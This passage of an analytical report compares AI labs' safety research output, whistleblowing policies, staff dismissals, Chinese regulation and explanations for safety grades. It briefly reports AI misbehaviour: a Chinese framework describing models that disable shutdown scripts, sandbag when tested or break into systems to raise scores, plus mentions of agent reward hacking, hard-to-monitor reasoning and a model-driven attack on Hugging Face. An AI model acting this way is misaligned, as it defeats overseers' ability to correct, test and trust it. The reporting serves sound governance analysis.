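Research papers are easier to count than safety staff. The institute's list of papers builds on Stein-Perlman's collection for AI Lab Watch and runs to the end of May 2026. It includes work that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm, such as research on how models work internally, and leaves out model cards and papers on hallucinations.

| Lab | Group | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January–May 2026 | Total |
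|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Newer (disputed) | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 |
| Google DeepMind | Established | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 |
| OpenAI | Established | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 |
| Meta | Established | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Alibaba Cloud | Established | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Z.ai | Established | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| xAI, DeepSeek, Mistral | Newer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Anthropic published all of the newer labs' safety papers, and in 2025 it published more than Google DeepMind and OpenAI combined. The established labs average 16 papers each and the newer ones 11.5, but if Anthropic is counted as established, the averages become 21 and zero. General research strength doesn't explain the ranking well, since Meta has talented researchers but published only nine safety papers in more than three years.

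The same three labs do the most to support outside safety researchers. OpenAI has committed $7.5 million to an alignment fund created by the UK AI Security Institute, Google DeepMind has a fund that gives out $5–15 million a year, and Anthropic funds and mentors research fellows for four months. The institute found no comparable programme at the other six. Some of those six help by releasing open weights, and DeepSeek also publishes checkpoints from partway through training, which let outsiders study how a model develops.

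Research output is a weak measure of safety staff's influence over releases. A company can publish a paper without delaying any product, and someone who spends months testing a model before launch may publish nothing.

A company can also discourage publication. Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" at OpenAI on research into the risks of AGI and said the communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what was appropriate to publish. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. If he was right, a low publication count could reflect a company's concern for its image as well as a lack of research.

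### Whistleblowing policies

Only two of the nine labs, Anthropic and OpenAI, publish a whistleblowing policy, which tells staff how to report wrongdoing and promises to protect them if they do. Anthropic's covers breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and since February 2026 employees have been able to ask informally whether something might be a breach. OpenAI's covers a wider range of misconduct. Google and Meta have told the institute about parts of their unpublished policies.

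The institute scored each policy on 29 points, most taken from international standards. It gave 0 out of 10 wherever it found no information, so a low score may mean that a policy is bad or just that it isn't public.

| Lab | Ways to report | Protection from retaliation | AI-specific rules | Average across all areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 8 | 7 | 10 | 5.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 6 | 8 | 9 | 5.6 |
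| OpenAI | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5.4 |
| Meta | 7 | 6 | 8 | 4.7 |
| xAI | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Mistral | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek, Z.ai | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 |

The top three are nearly tied, but their policies have different gaps. OpenAI promises to acknowledge a report within a week and give feedback within three months, while Anthropic sets neither deadline. Anthropic lets anonymous reporters exchange messages securely with investigators, a feature the institute did not find at OpenAI. None of the nine promises to monitor for retaliation in the year after an investigation ends.

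California's SB 53 now requires large developers to give staff an anonymous internal channel for reporting catastrophic risks, with monthly updates on the investigation. It also protects employees who take such concerns to the authorities.

The institute's reviewers found that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba did not match their policies. In January 2026 OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, an executive who had opposed a planned erotica feature for ChatGPT. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination, which she denies. A DeepMind engineer of Palestinian heritage claims that Google dismissed him for protesting against its military work for Israel. Google denies firing him for his opinions.

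Meta obtained an arbitration order that stops Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director, from promoting her memoir, with a $50,000 penalty for each breach. Meta relied on a non-disparagement agreement, a contract not to criticise the company. Its policy scored 0 for exempting safety warnings from such agreements, so its conduct here is consistent with its policy.

Most of these disputes have little to do with dangerous AI. Alibaba's 2021 case involves an employee it dismissed after she publicly accused her manager of sexual assault. The evidence on Google includes the case of a sales employee whose whistleblowing claims a judge later rejected. These cases suggest how a company treats people who embarrass it, but a company as large as Google will have more employment disputes than Mistral however well it behaves. The institute found no public retaliation cases at Anthropic, DeepSeek, Z.ai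 or Mistral up to June 2026.

### Devin Kim's case against xAI

On 9 June 2026 Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, sued the company and SpaceX in a California court, alleging retaliation and wrongful discharge. By his account, summarised in Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), he joined xAI in 2024 and rose to a leadership position within months. He says he complained repeatedly that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed" that it would break the law, for example by helping to spread weapons of mass destruction.

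Kim mainly blames Jimmy Ba, a co-founder who has since left (Mullick, 2026, *Former xAI engineer alleges he was fired after raising Grok safety concerns*). According to Kim, Musk expected proper safety testing, but Ba ignored Musk's instructions and rejected the safeguards Kim proposed. Kim says Ba fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present to the company's leaders on AI safety. Neither xAI nor SpaceX had responded publicly when these reports appeared.

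These are one side's allegations, and Kim is seeking damages. He filed three days before SpaceX's planned stock market listing, when the company had most reason to avoid bad publicity. He now leads the Center for AI Safety, an AI-risk nonprofit, so he has a professional interest in the subject as well as expertise. Still, his account fits the reviewers' finding about xAI's safety team, which was based on evidence the institute had stopped collecting six days before he sued.

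If Kim is right, xAI had the talent to recognize the danger. Someone there saw it, and Ba, the manager who overruled him, had co-invented Adam, one of the most widely used methods for training neural networks. Ba's experience would have helped him understand the warning, but he did not act on it.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI appears to have far more safety staff than xAI, but it too has dismissed some who say they were doing their jobs. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) covered the dismissals on 2 October, four days after the company confirmed that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra.

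Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who had all worked on safety for years, describe their roles in the open letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Korbak was the technical contact for METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and had studied why the written reasoning of OpenAI's newest models had become harder to monitor. Wang co-led the work on safety cases. Balesni tested models for misalignment and took part in the Hugging Face investigation.

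OpenAI and the researchers it dismissed disagree about the reason. On 9 October the company said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the decision was "not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak says the company told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in, but gave no details. He says talking to METR was his job.

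Balesni was working with other companies on keeping AI systems monitorable. According to the letter, he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired the three employees for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. They deny being the source of a leak to The Information. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that they consider the stated reasons for their firing pretexts and fear that OpenAI will retreat from a recent safety commitment, both of which OpenAI denies.

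Outsiders can't settle this without knowing what the three shared and which rules applied at the time. Both sides may be partly right, since the researchers could have broken a written rule that colleagues routinely ignored. That would fit their complaint that conduct OpenAI considered normal in September had become grounds for dismissal.

OpenAI's whistleblowing policy had already scored 0 for protecting staff who report AI risks to outside safety bodies, while Anthropic's and Google's both scored 10. OpenAI told the institute that it protects disclosures to government agencies that enforce the law, but METR is a private nonprofit. METR's investigations also depend on what employees are willing to explain. If staff can't tell what they're allowed to share, they will probably tell outside evaluators less, whether or not OpenAI had good grounds in this case.

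### What resignations can show

Other safety researchers have left by choice. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that researchers responsible for safety guardrails at OpenAI and Anthropic resigned publicly within about a week of each other in February 2026. On 9 September Jacob Coxon announced that he had left Anthropic because he feared AI could cause human extinction. According to *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), public attention to AI risk surged after his post and grew further when the heads of AI companies called for a slowdown.

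More recently, another former Anthropic researcher, Shaya Zarkesh, criticised the company's strategy in a letter to his old colleagues. He argued that Anthropic can do little to influence other labs by example unless they trust it and communicate with it, according to EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026).

Such departures could mean that a lab ignores its safety staff, or that it hires people who care about safety and lets them speak. The number of departures can't show which is true. A lab that loses 5 percent of its 300 safety researchers in a year has 15 departures, while a lab that loses half of its ten has five. A lab with no safety researchers will have no resignations of this kind, which may be one reason the newer labs other than Anthropic have had so few.

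A public resignation is stronger evidence of a bad culture when speaking out costs the person money. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he was prepared to give up equity worth about 85 percent of his family's net worth rather than sign a non-disparagement agreement. Other staff probably stayed silent to keep their equity. OpenAI now says it uses such agreements only when both sides promise not to criticise each other, and Anthropic renounced them in severance contracts in July 2024. A public resignation in 2026 is therefore weaker evidence than one in early 2024. But people who resign over extinction risk have usually also concluded that they could not change enough from inside, and being free to speak does not show that they were wrong.

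### What a large safety staff can do

A lab with more safety researchers has more people who can spot a problem, but at most labs executives decide whether to release the model. Staff have more informal power when they act together. At OpenAI, 394 employees, roughly 9 percent of the current workforce, signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes leading researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic as reshaping their companies, and *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that Google employees have also joined public campaigns on AI policy.

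A large staff also makes it harder to remove critics quietly. The three researchers at OpenAI published their letter about a week after losing their jobs, and could address it to three bodies responsible for safety. Kim's dismissal from xAI became a public controversy only when he sued nine months later, by which time the Grok image scandal was over. Publicity let colleagues, regulators and METR question OpenAI's decision while it was still recent, although it did not get the researchers their jobs back.

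## Country, money, mission and capability as other explanations

OpenAI is eight years older than xAI, but the two also differ in who founded them, how they are governed and how good their models are. Any of these differences could explain why OpenAI has a large safety staff and xAI seems to have hardly any. Every comparison between established and newer labs has the same problem. The most likely confounders, meaning other differences between the two groups that could explain a difference in safety, are country, money, mission and capability.

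A lab's age can't determine its country, so comparing labs within one country removes country as a confounder. Money and capability are harder to separate from age because they often increase with it, as a lab has more time to find customers and improve its models. If older labs were safer only because they were richer, age would still matter indirectly, and controlling for money would hide that effect.

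### What Chinese law requires

If country explains the grades, labs under the same government should score about the same. China's three labs roughly do, with two D minuses and an F. Their grades are low even though China regulates AI more directly than the United States does. One possible reason is that American labs voluntarily publish frameworks and system cards, which raters can read, whereas Chinese labs are mostly accountable to the state. The Future of Life Institute considers it unclear whether companies are more likely to follow their own voluntary promises, which are common in America, or draft laws and standards, which are common in China.

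Before a Chinese company offers a chatbot to the public, it must assess the service's security and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator. It must also record where its training data came from and make the model refuse certain requests. Since September 2025 it has had to label AI-generated content as a national standard prescribes, according to the law firm DLA Piper's guide *Artificial Intelligence in China*. Regulators can fine the company up to 50 million yuan (about $7 million) or 5 percent of turnover, suspend the service, or revoke the company's licence.

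Companies mostly follow the technical standard GB/T 45654-2025 for the security assessment. It is formally voluntary, but regulators refer to it when they judge whether a company has met the binding rules, so few companies can safely ignore it. Its 2024 predecessor called for a service to refuse at least 95 percent of a set of prohibited questions and no more than 5 percent of a set of legitimate ones.

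Chinese regulators are also adding rules and enforcing them more actively, according to The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*. Measures on humanlike chatbots took effect in July 2026. They ban virtual partners for minors and require parental consent for users under 14, according to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, an issue of the safety organisation Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China. Meta's 2025 rulebook, which allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children, would presumably have broken these rules.

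Chinese law addresses catastrophic risks much less. As of June 2026, no binding national rule explicitly covered the dangers of frontier models or specified how companies should assess them. Shenzhen requires risk assessments for high-risk uses of AI, but its regulation doesn't apply to the models of Z.ai, DeepSeek or Alibaba, which are based elsewhere. A draft standard from Shanghai lists biological weapons, deception and self-replication among the dangerous capabilities of large models, but its detailed testing requirement covers only cyberattacks.

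After visiting the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) also found, in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, that Chinese labs generally treat safety as compliance and not as a research priority of their own. Regulators cared mostly about information security and politically sensitive content. The labs paid little attention to weapons and hardly any to loss of control, although some Chinese safety institutes had begun to study it.

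Chinese official thinking has changed faster than the labs' priorities. In September 2026, the national standards committee TC260 published *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* under the CAC's guidance. The framework describes models that disable shutdown scripts, deliberately do worse when they detect a test, or break into outside systems to improve a score. It also warns about weaknesses in the safeguards on open models, which all three Chinese labs release.

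Even so, the framework gives first priority to promoting innovation and is probably not binding. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, described the previous version as non-binding but a possible preview of later standards and regulation. China has also started building the capacity to test for such risks. AI Safety in China reports that a major state-backed testing institution has added frontier risks to its safety benchmark. But Graylin and colleagues found little public evidence that the most technically capable evaluator, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, can demand access to a company's model before release.

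### What Chinese companies promise

Chinese companies have also made voluntary commitments, including a set organised by CAICT, a state-linked research institute. Companies renewed this set at the 2025 Shanghai conference with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks. DeepSeek was conspicuously absent from the second round, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*.

In November 2026 Alibaba became one of 20 founders of a pact on AI agents, led by CAICT. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) lists its eight measures, which include better security and internal oversight but also faster deployment of agents in industry. Because the pact also promotes agents, joining it is weaker evidence of caution than joining one that might delay a product.

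Western raters could easily miss some of what Chinese labs do, because a company files its security assessment with the government and doesn't have to publish it. But the AI Safety Index already gives Chinese labs some credit for the law they work under. The institute says the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek largely reflect China's regulatory environment rather than safety leadership. Unpublished compliance work therefore probably explains only a small part of their low grades, especially since most of it would concern content rather than weapons or loss of control.

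*Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk* is more critical of the Chinese labs than the Index is, claiming that every Chinese frontier company has worse safety and transparency practices than xAI. The Index's panel put Z.ai and Alibaba above xAI but gave xAI a slightly higher grade for risk assessment, so the comparison with xAI depends on how much weight one gives to testing for catastrophic risks.

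### Older and newer labs in the same country

Comparing labs in the same country shows whether newer ones score lower under the same national rules. The table counts Google DeepMind as American because its parent company is.

| Pairs compared | Established lab higher, winter 2025 | Established lab higher, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| xAI with OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| DeepSeek with Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
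| Anthropic with OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| All same-country pairs | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

In summer 2026 the established lab did better in all five comparisons with xAI or DeepSeek, so country can't be the whole reason those two failed. The winter results were much less clear, and Anthropic did better than all three established American labs in both editions. A lab's age fits these comparisons reasonably well only if one uses the latest edition and leaves out Anthropic.

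Country explains some of the differences. The five American labs averaged 1.78 in summer 2026 and the three Chinese labs 0.74. Country accounts for about 53 percent of the variance in scores among the nine labs, while age accounts for 8 percent, or 49 percent if Anthropic counts as established. The figure for country is somewhat inflated because France has only one lab, which necessarily matches its national average.

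But the American labs range from 0.65 to 2.66, almost twice the gap between the two national averages. xAI scored below two of the three Chinese labs, even though it could have followed the example of several better-rated companies under the same federal government. The differences within China are smaller. DeepSeek scored about 0.4 points below Alibaba and Z.ai, which is less than the change in its own score between editions. Still, the gap has some concrete reasons. Z.ai answered the institute's survey, and the reviewers praised Alibaba for better benchmark results than they had expected and for being open about its models' misbehaviour.

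People at the Shanghai conference gave Graylin another country-based explanation. They said that American restrictions on chip exports leave Chinese labs with less computing power for safety tests, and that labs short of resources are more likely to cut corners. This is plausible for large evaluations, which can use a lot of computing power. But a safety framework or a whistleblowing policy takes almost no computing power, and none of the three labs has published either. Mistral, which is not subject to these restrictions, also lacks both.

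Mistral came last despite being based in the European Union, but this is only limited evidence against the idea that strict national law produces safe labs. The EU's rules apply to any company that sells models there, including the large American labs, so they can't explain why Mistral scored lower. Some compliance deadlines had also not yet arrived when the panel graded the companies. Mistral's grade does show that the prospect of regulation had not been enough to make it publish much about its safety work.

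### Money

A rich lab can afford more safety staff and can more easily bear the cost of a delay. If money were the main explanation, Google and Meta should lead, because Alphabet's revenue was about $400 billion in 2025 and Meta's about $200 billion. Google DeepMind came third, which fits fairly well, but Meta scored only half as high as Anthropic, a far smaller company.

Alibaba and Z.ai don't fit the money explanation either. Alibaba's annual revenue is well over $100 billion, whereas Z.ai raised only about $560 million when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Yet they scored almost the same, and of the two, only Z.ai answered the survey. Mistral does fit, as its largest funding round by the end of 2025 was €1.7 billion, which is small by frontier standards.

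xAI became much richer between the two editions of the Index. It raised $20 billion in January 2026, a month before SpaceX bought it. Over roughly the same period its score fell by 0.52 points. It takes time to turn money into an experienced safety team, so one shouldn't expect all the benefits within four months. But a company with those resources could certainly have answered 35 questions, as it had for earlier editions.

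DeepSeek may soon provide a better test. Liang's hedge fund financed the company without outside investors until June 2026, when DeepSeek raised more than $7 billion in its first outside round. *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* (Dina, 2026) reports that Liang put in a controlling share. In October, *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026) collected reports that DeepSeek was raising at least another $12 billion and possibly $15 billion.

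DeepSeek had not revealed the details of its fundraiser by 20 November, but registration records showed by then that the investors included Tencent, the battery maker CATL and two state-owned companies, China Mobile and China Telecom, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*.

The Index's evidence predates both rounds, so DeepSeek's F is based on a period when the lab had much less money than it has now. Its grades should improve over the next few editions if a lack of money was holding back its safety work. If they don't, money was probably not the main obstacle.

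A lab's source of income may matter more than the amount. Graylin and colleagues describe DeepSeek as partly state-owned and without a conventional business model. They say its valuation rests on its status as a national champion and on expected government support. Such a company loses little when foreign customers dislike its lack of disclosure. Other Chinese labs may have more to lose, because a growing share of their revenue comes from abroad.

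### Mission and leadership

A lab whose founders set out to make AI safe should do more safety work than one whose founders mainly wanted a successful product. Five of the nine labs differ clearly enough in their aims and structure to compare.

| Lab | Founding purpose | Legal check on owners | Leaders' public position on risk | Governance grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Develop advanced AI with safety as the central aim | Benefit corporation; trust gains power to choose most of the board | Warn of catastrophe; mostly support regulation | B |
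| OpenAI | Make sure AGI benefits all of humanity | Benefit corporation under a nonprofit foundation | Warn of serious risks; opposed California's SB 53 | C |
| xAI | Understand the universe | Dropped benefit-corporation status in 2024 | Musk has warned of extinction for years | F |
| DeepSeek | Reach AGI | None known; Liang has voting control | Little on record | F |
| Mistral | Build open models in Europe | None known | Play down or dismiss frontier risks | F |

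Anthropic and Mistral fit the mission explanation very well. Anthropic was founded around safety and came first, while the institute's reviewers considered Mistral the most dismissive of frontier risks and placed it last. DeepSeek fits too, though less is known about its leaders' views. Jiang (2026) reports in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* that Liang repeatedly told investors in May 2026 that he remained committed to AGI. That shows great ambition but doesn't show how he would handle the risks.

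xAI is the main counterexample. In March 2023, the month he incorporated xAI, Musk signed a public call for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. He later supported SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor vetoed. Anyone who judged xAI by its founder's warnings and its original legal status would have expected it to do quite well. The institute's reviewers instead noted a gap between Musk's statements and the company's conduct. Kim's allegation that Ba ignored Musk's instructions suggests one way this could happen.

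The reviewers saw a gap similar to xAI's between the public messages of Google DeepMind's Hassabis and the lobbying by Google, which they called "largely uncooperative on policy". They also criticised OpenAI's changing positions on state laws and its connection to Leading the Future, a political fund that has campaigned against strict AI regulation. Leaders' speeches are thus a poor guide to what a company does. Legal structure seems a somewhat better guide, and xAI's now differs from those of Anthropic and OpenAI.

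Meta provides some evidence that changes in leadership matter. Yann LeCun, the first director of its AI laboratory, long dismissed fears of extinction. He left at the end of 2025, after Wang had taken over the company's frontier work. The reviewers noticed that Meta took the risks of advanced AI more seriously after the reshuffle, and it was the only lab whose score rose in summer 2026, though its age and wealth had hardly changed. But California's new law took effect in the same period, so the new leadership may not fully explain the improvement.

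Anthropic's high grade suggests that founders' aims matter more than a lab's age, but its founders also brought experience from OpenAI, which could explain the grade instead. Distinguishing the two explanations would require a frontier lab whose founders cared deeply about safety but had never trained a large model, and none of the nine labs fits that description.

Mistral and xAI also had experienced founders but received failing grades, which suggests that experience alone is not enough for a good safety record. Anthropic probably did better because of its aims, but nobody knows whether those aims would have produced a good safety record without experience.

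A lab can also use a safety mission to justify taking risks. Several reviewers accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of "racing towards recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems develop better versions of themselves. Such a mission may improve a lab's testing but make the lab less willing to stop, as Anthropic's argument for dropping its pause commitment illustrates.

### Distance from the frontier

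The three labs with the highest scores also make the strongest public models. There are good reasons to expect a link, though it could be a coincidence. A weak model can't give much help with a biological weapon, so its developer has less to test and fewer safeguards to build. Governments and outside researchers also watch the leading models most closely. In June 2026, for example, the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its release, citing national security.

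Meta fits this explanation fairly well. It concluded that its Muse Spark model, without safeguards, reached the company's "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological weapons, and it published detailed tests and added protections. Meta may have become more careful partly because it had built a model that required more care.

The labs that rely on open weights are slightly behind those with closed models. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, trailed the best public closed model by about three months. In October, the research group Epoch AI had put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral may be further behind than Moonshot. DeepSeek was outside Arena's top ten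 in April 2026, though it released V4 soon afterwards.

These gaps are too short to excuse publishing no tests. A lab that was seven months behind in June 2026 had models about as capable as the best of November 2025. By then Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI were publishing tests of whether their models could help with weapons or cyberattacks. Even a lab a year behind would have matched the best models of June 2025, just after Anthropic published its system card for Claude Opus 4. Yet the institute found no published tests of this kind for the latest models from DeepSeek, Alibaba or Mistral, and no details of any from Z.ai.

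Z.ai had measured one relevant ability. Its technical report on GLM-5 gives a score of 43.2 percent on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find flaws in real software. Z.ai presented the score as a measure of the model's skill, not as part of a risk assessment. A lab that can run such a test to advertise its model can also use the result to decide what safeguards the model needs.

xAI is a problem for this explanation too. Grok 4 led several public benchmarks when it came out in July 2025, so xAI had about as much reason to test as anyone, but it took six weeks to publish a model card. Being at the frontier created the need for caution without making the company cautious.

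More recent developments fit the capability explanation better. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages in September 2026, and that DeepSeek had worked on reducing reward hacking by agents. In October it reported that Moonshot had restricted the use of Kimi for cyberattacks. Chinese labs may be taking more care as their models become more dangerous. But they may simply be following their regulator, the CAC, which had also begun to warn about loss of control by then.

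Capability can lower a lab's grade as well as raise it. The panel counts incidents like the attack on Hugging Face against a lab, and only a highly capable model could have carried out that attack. The leaders' high scores therefore can't simply be a reward for having the best models.

### The nine labs against each explanation

In the final comparison, a grade of C or better counts as high and any lower grade counts as low. Each explanation predicts high grades for a different set of labs: established labs, American labs, labs with tens of billions of dollars available by June 2026, labs with a founding purpose or legal structure that puts safety ahead of profit, and labs with the strongest models. "Yes" means the explanation correctly predicts the lab's grade.

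OpenAI, DeepSeek and Mistral fit all five explanations, so they can't show which one is right. Anthropic, Meta, Alibaba, Z.ai and xAI are more informative. No lab clearly contradicts the mission or capability explanations, but these also require the most judgement. Someone who already knows the grades can too easily decide that a lab's mission was sincere or its models good enough.

| Lab | Grade | Age | Country | Money | Mission | Capability |
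|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | No (yes if counted as established) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | No | No | No | Yes | Partly |
| Z.ai | D- | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | F | Yes | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| DeepSeek | F | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
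| Mistral | F | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
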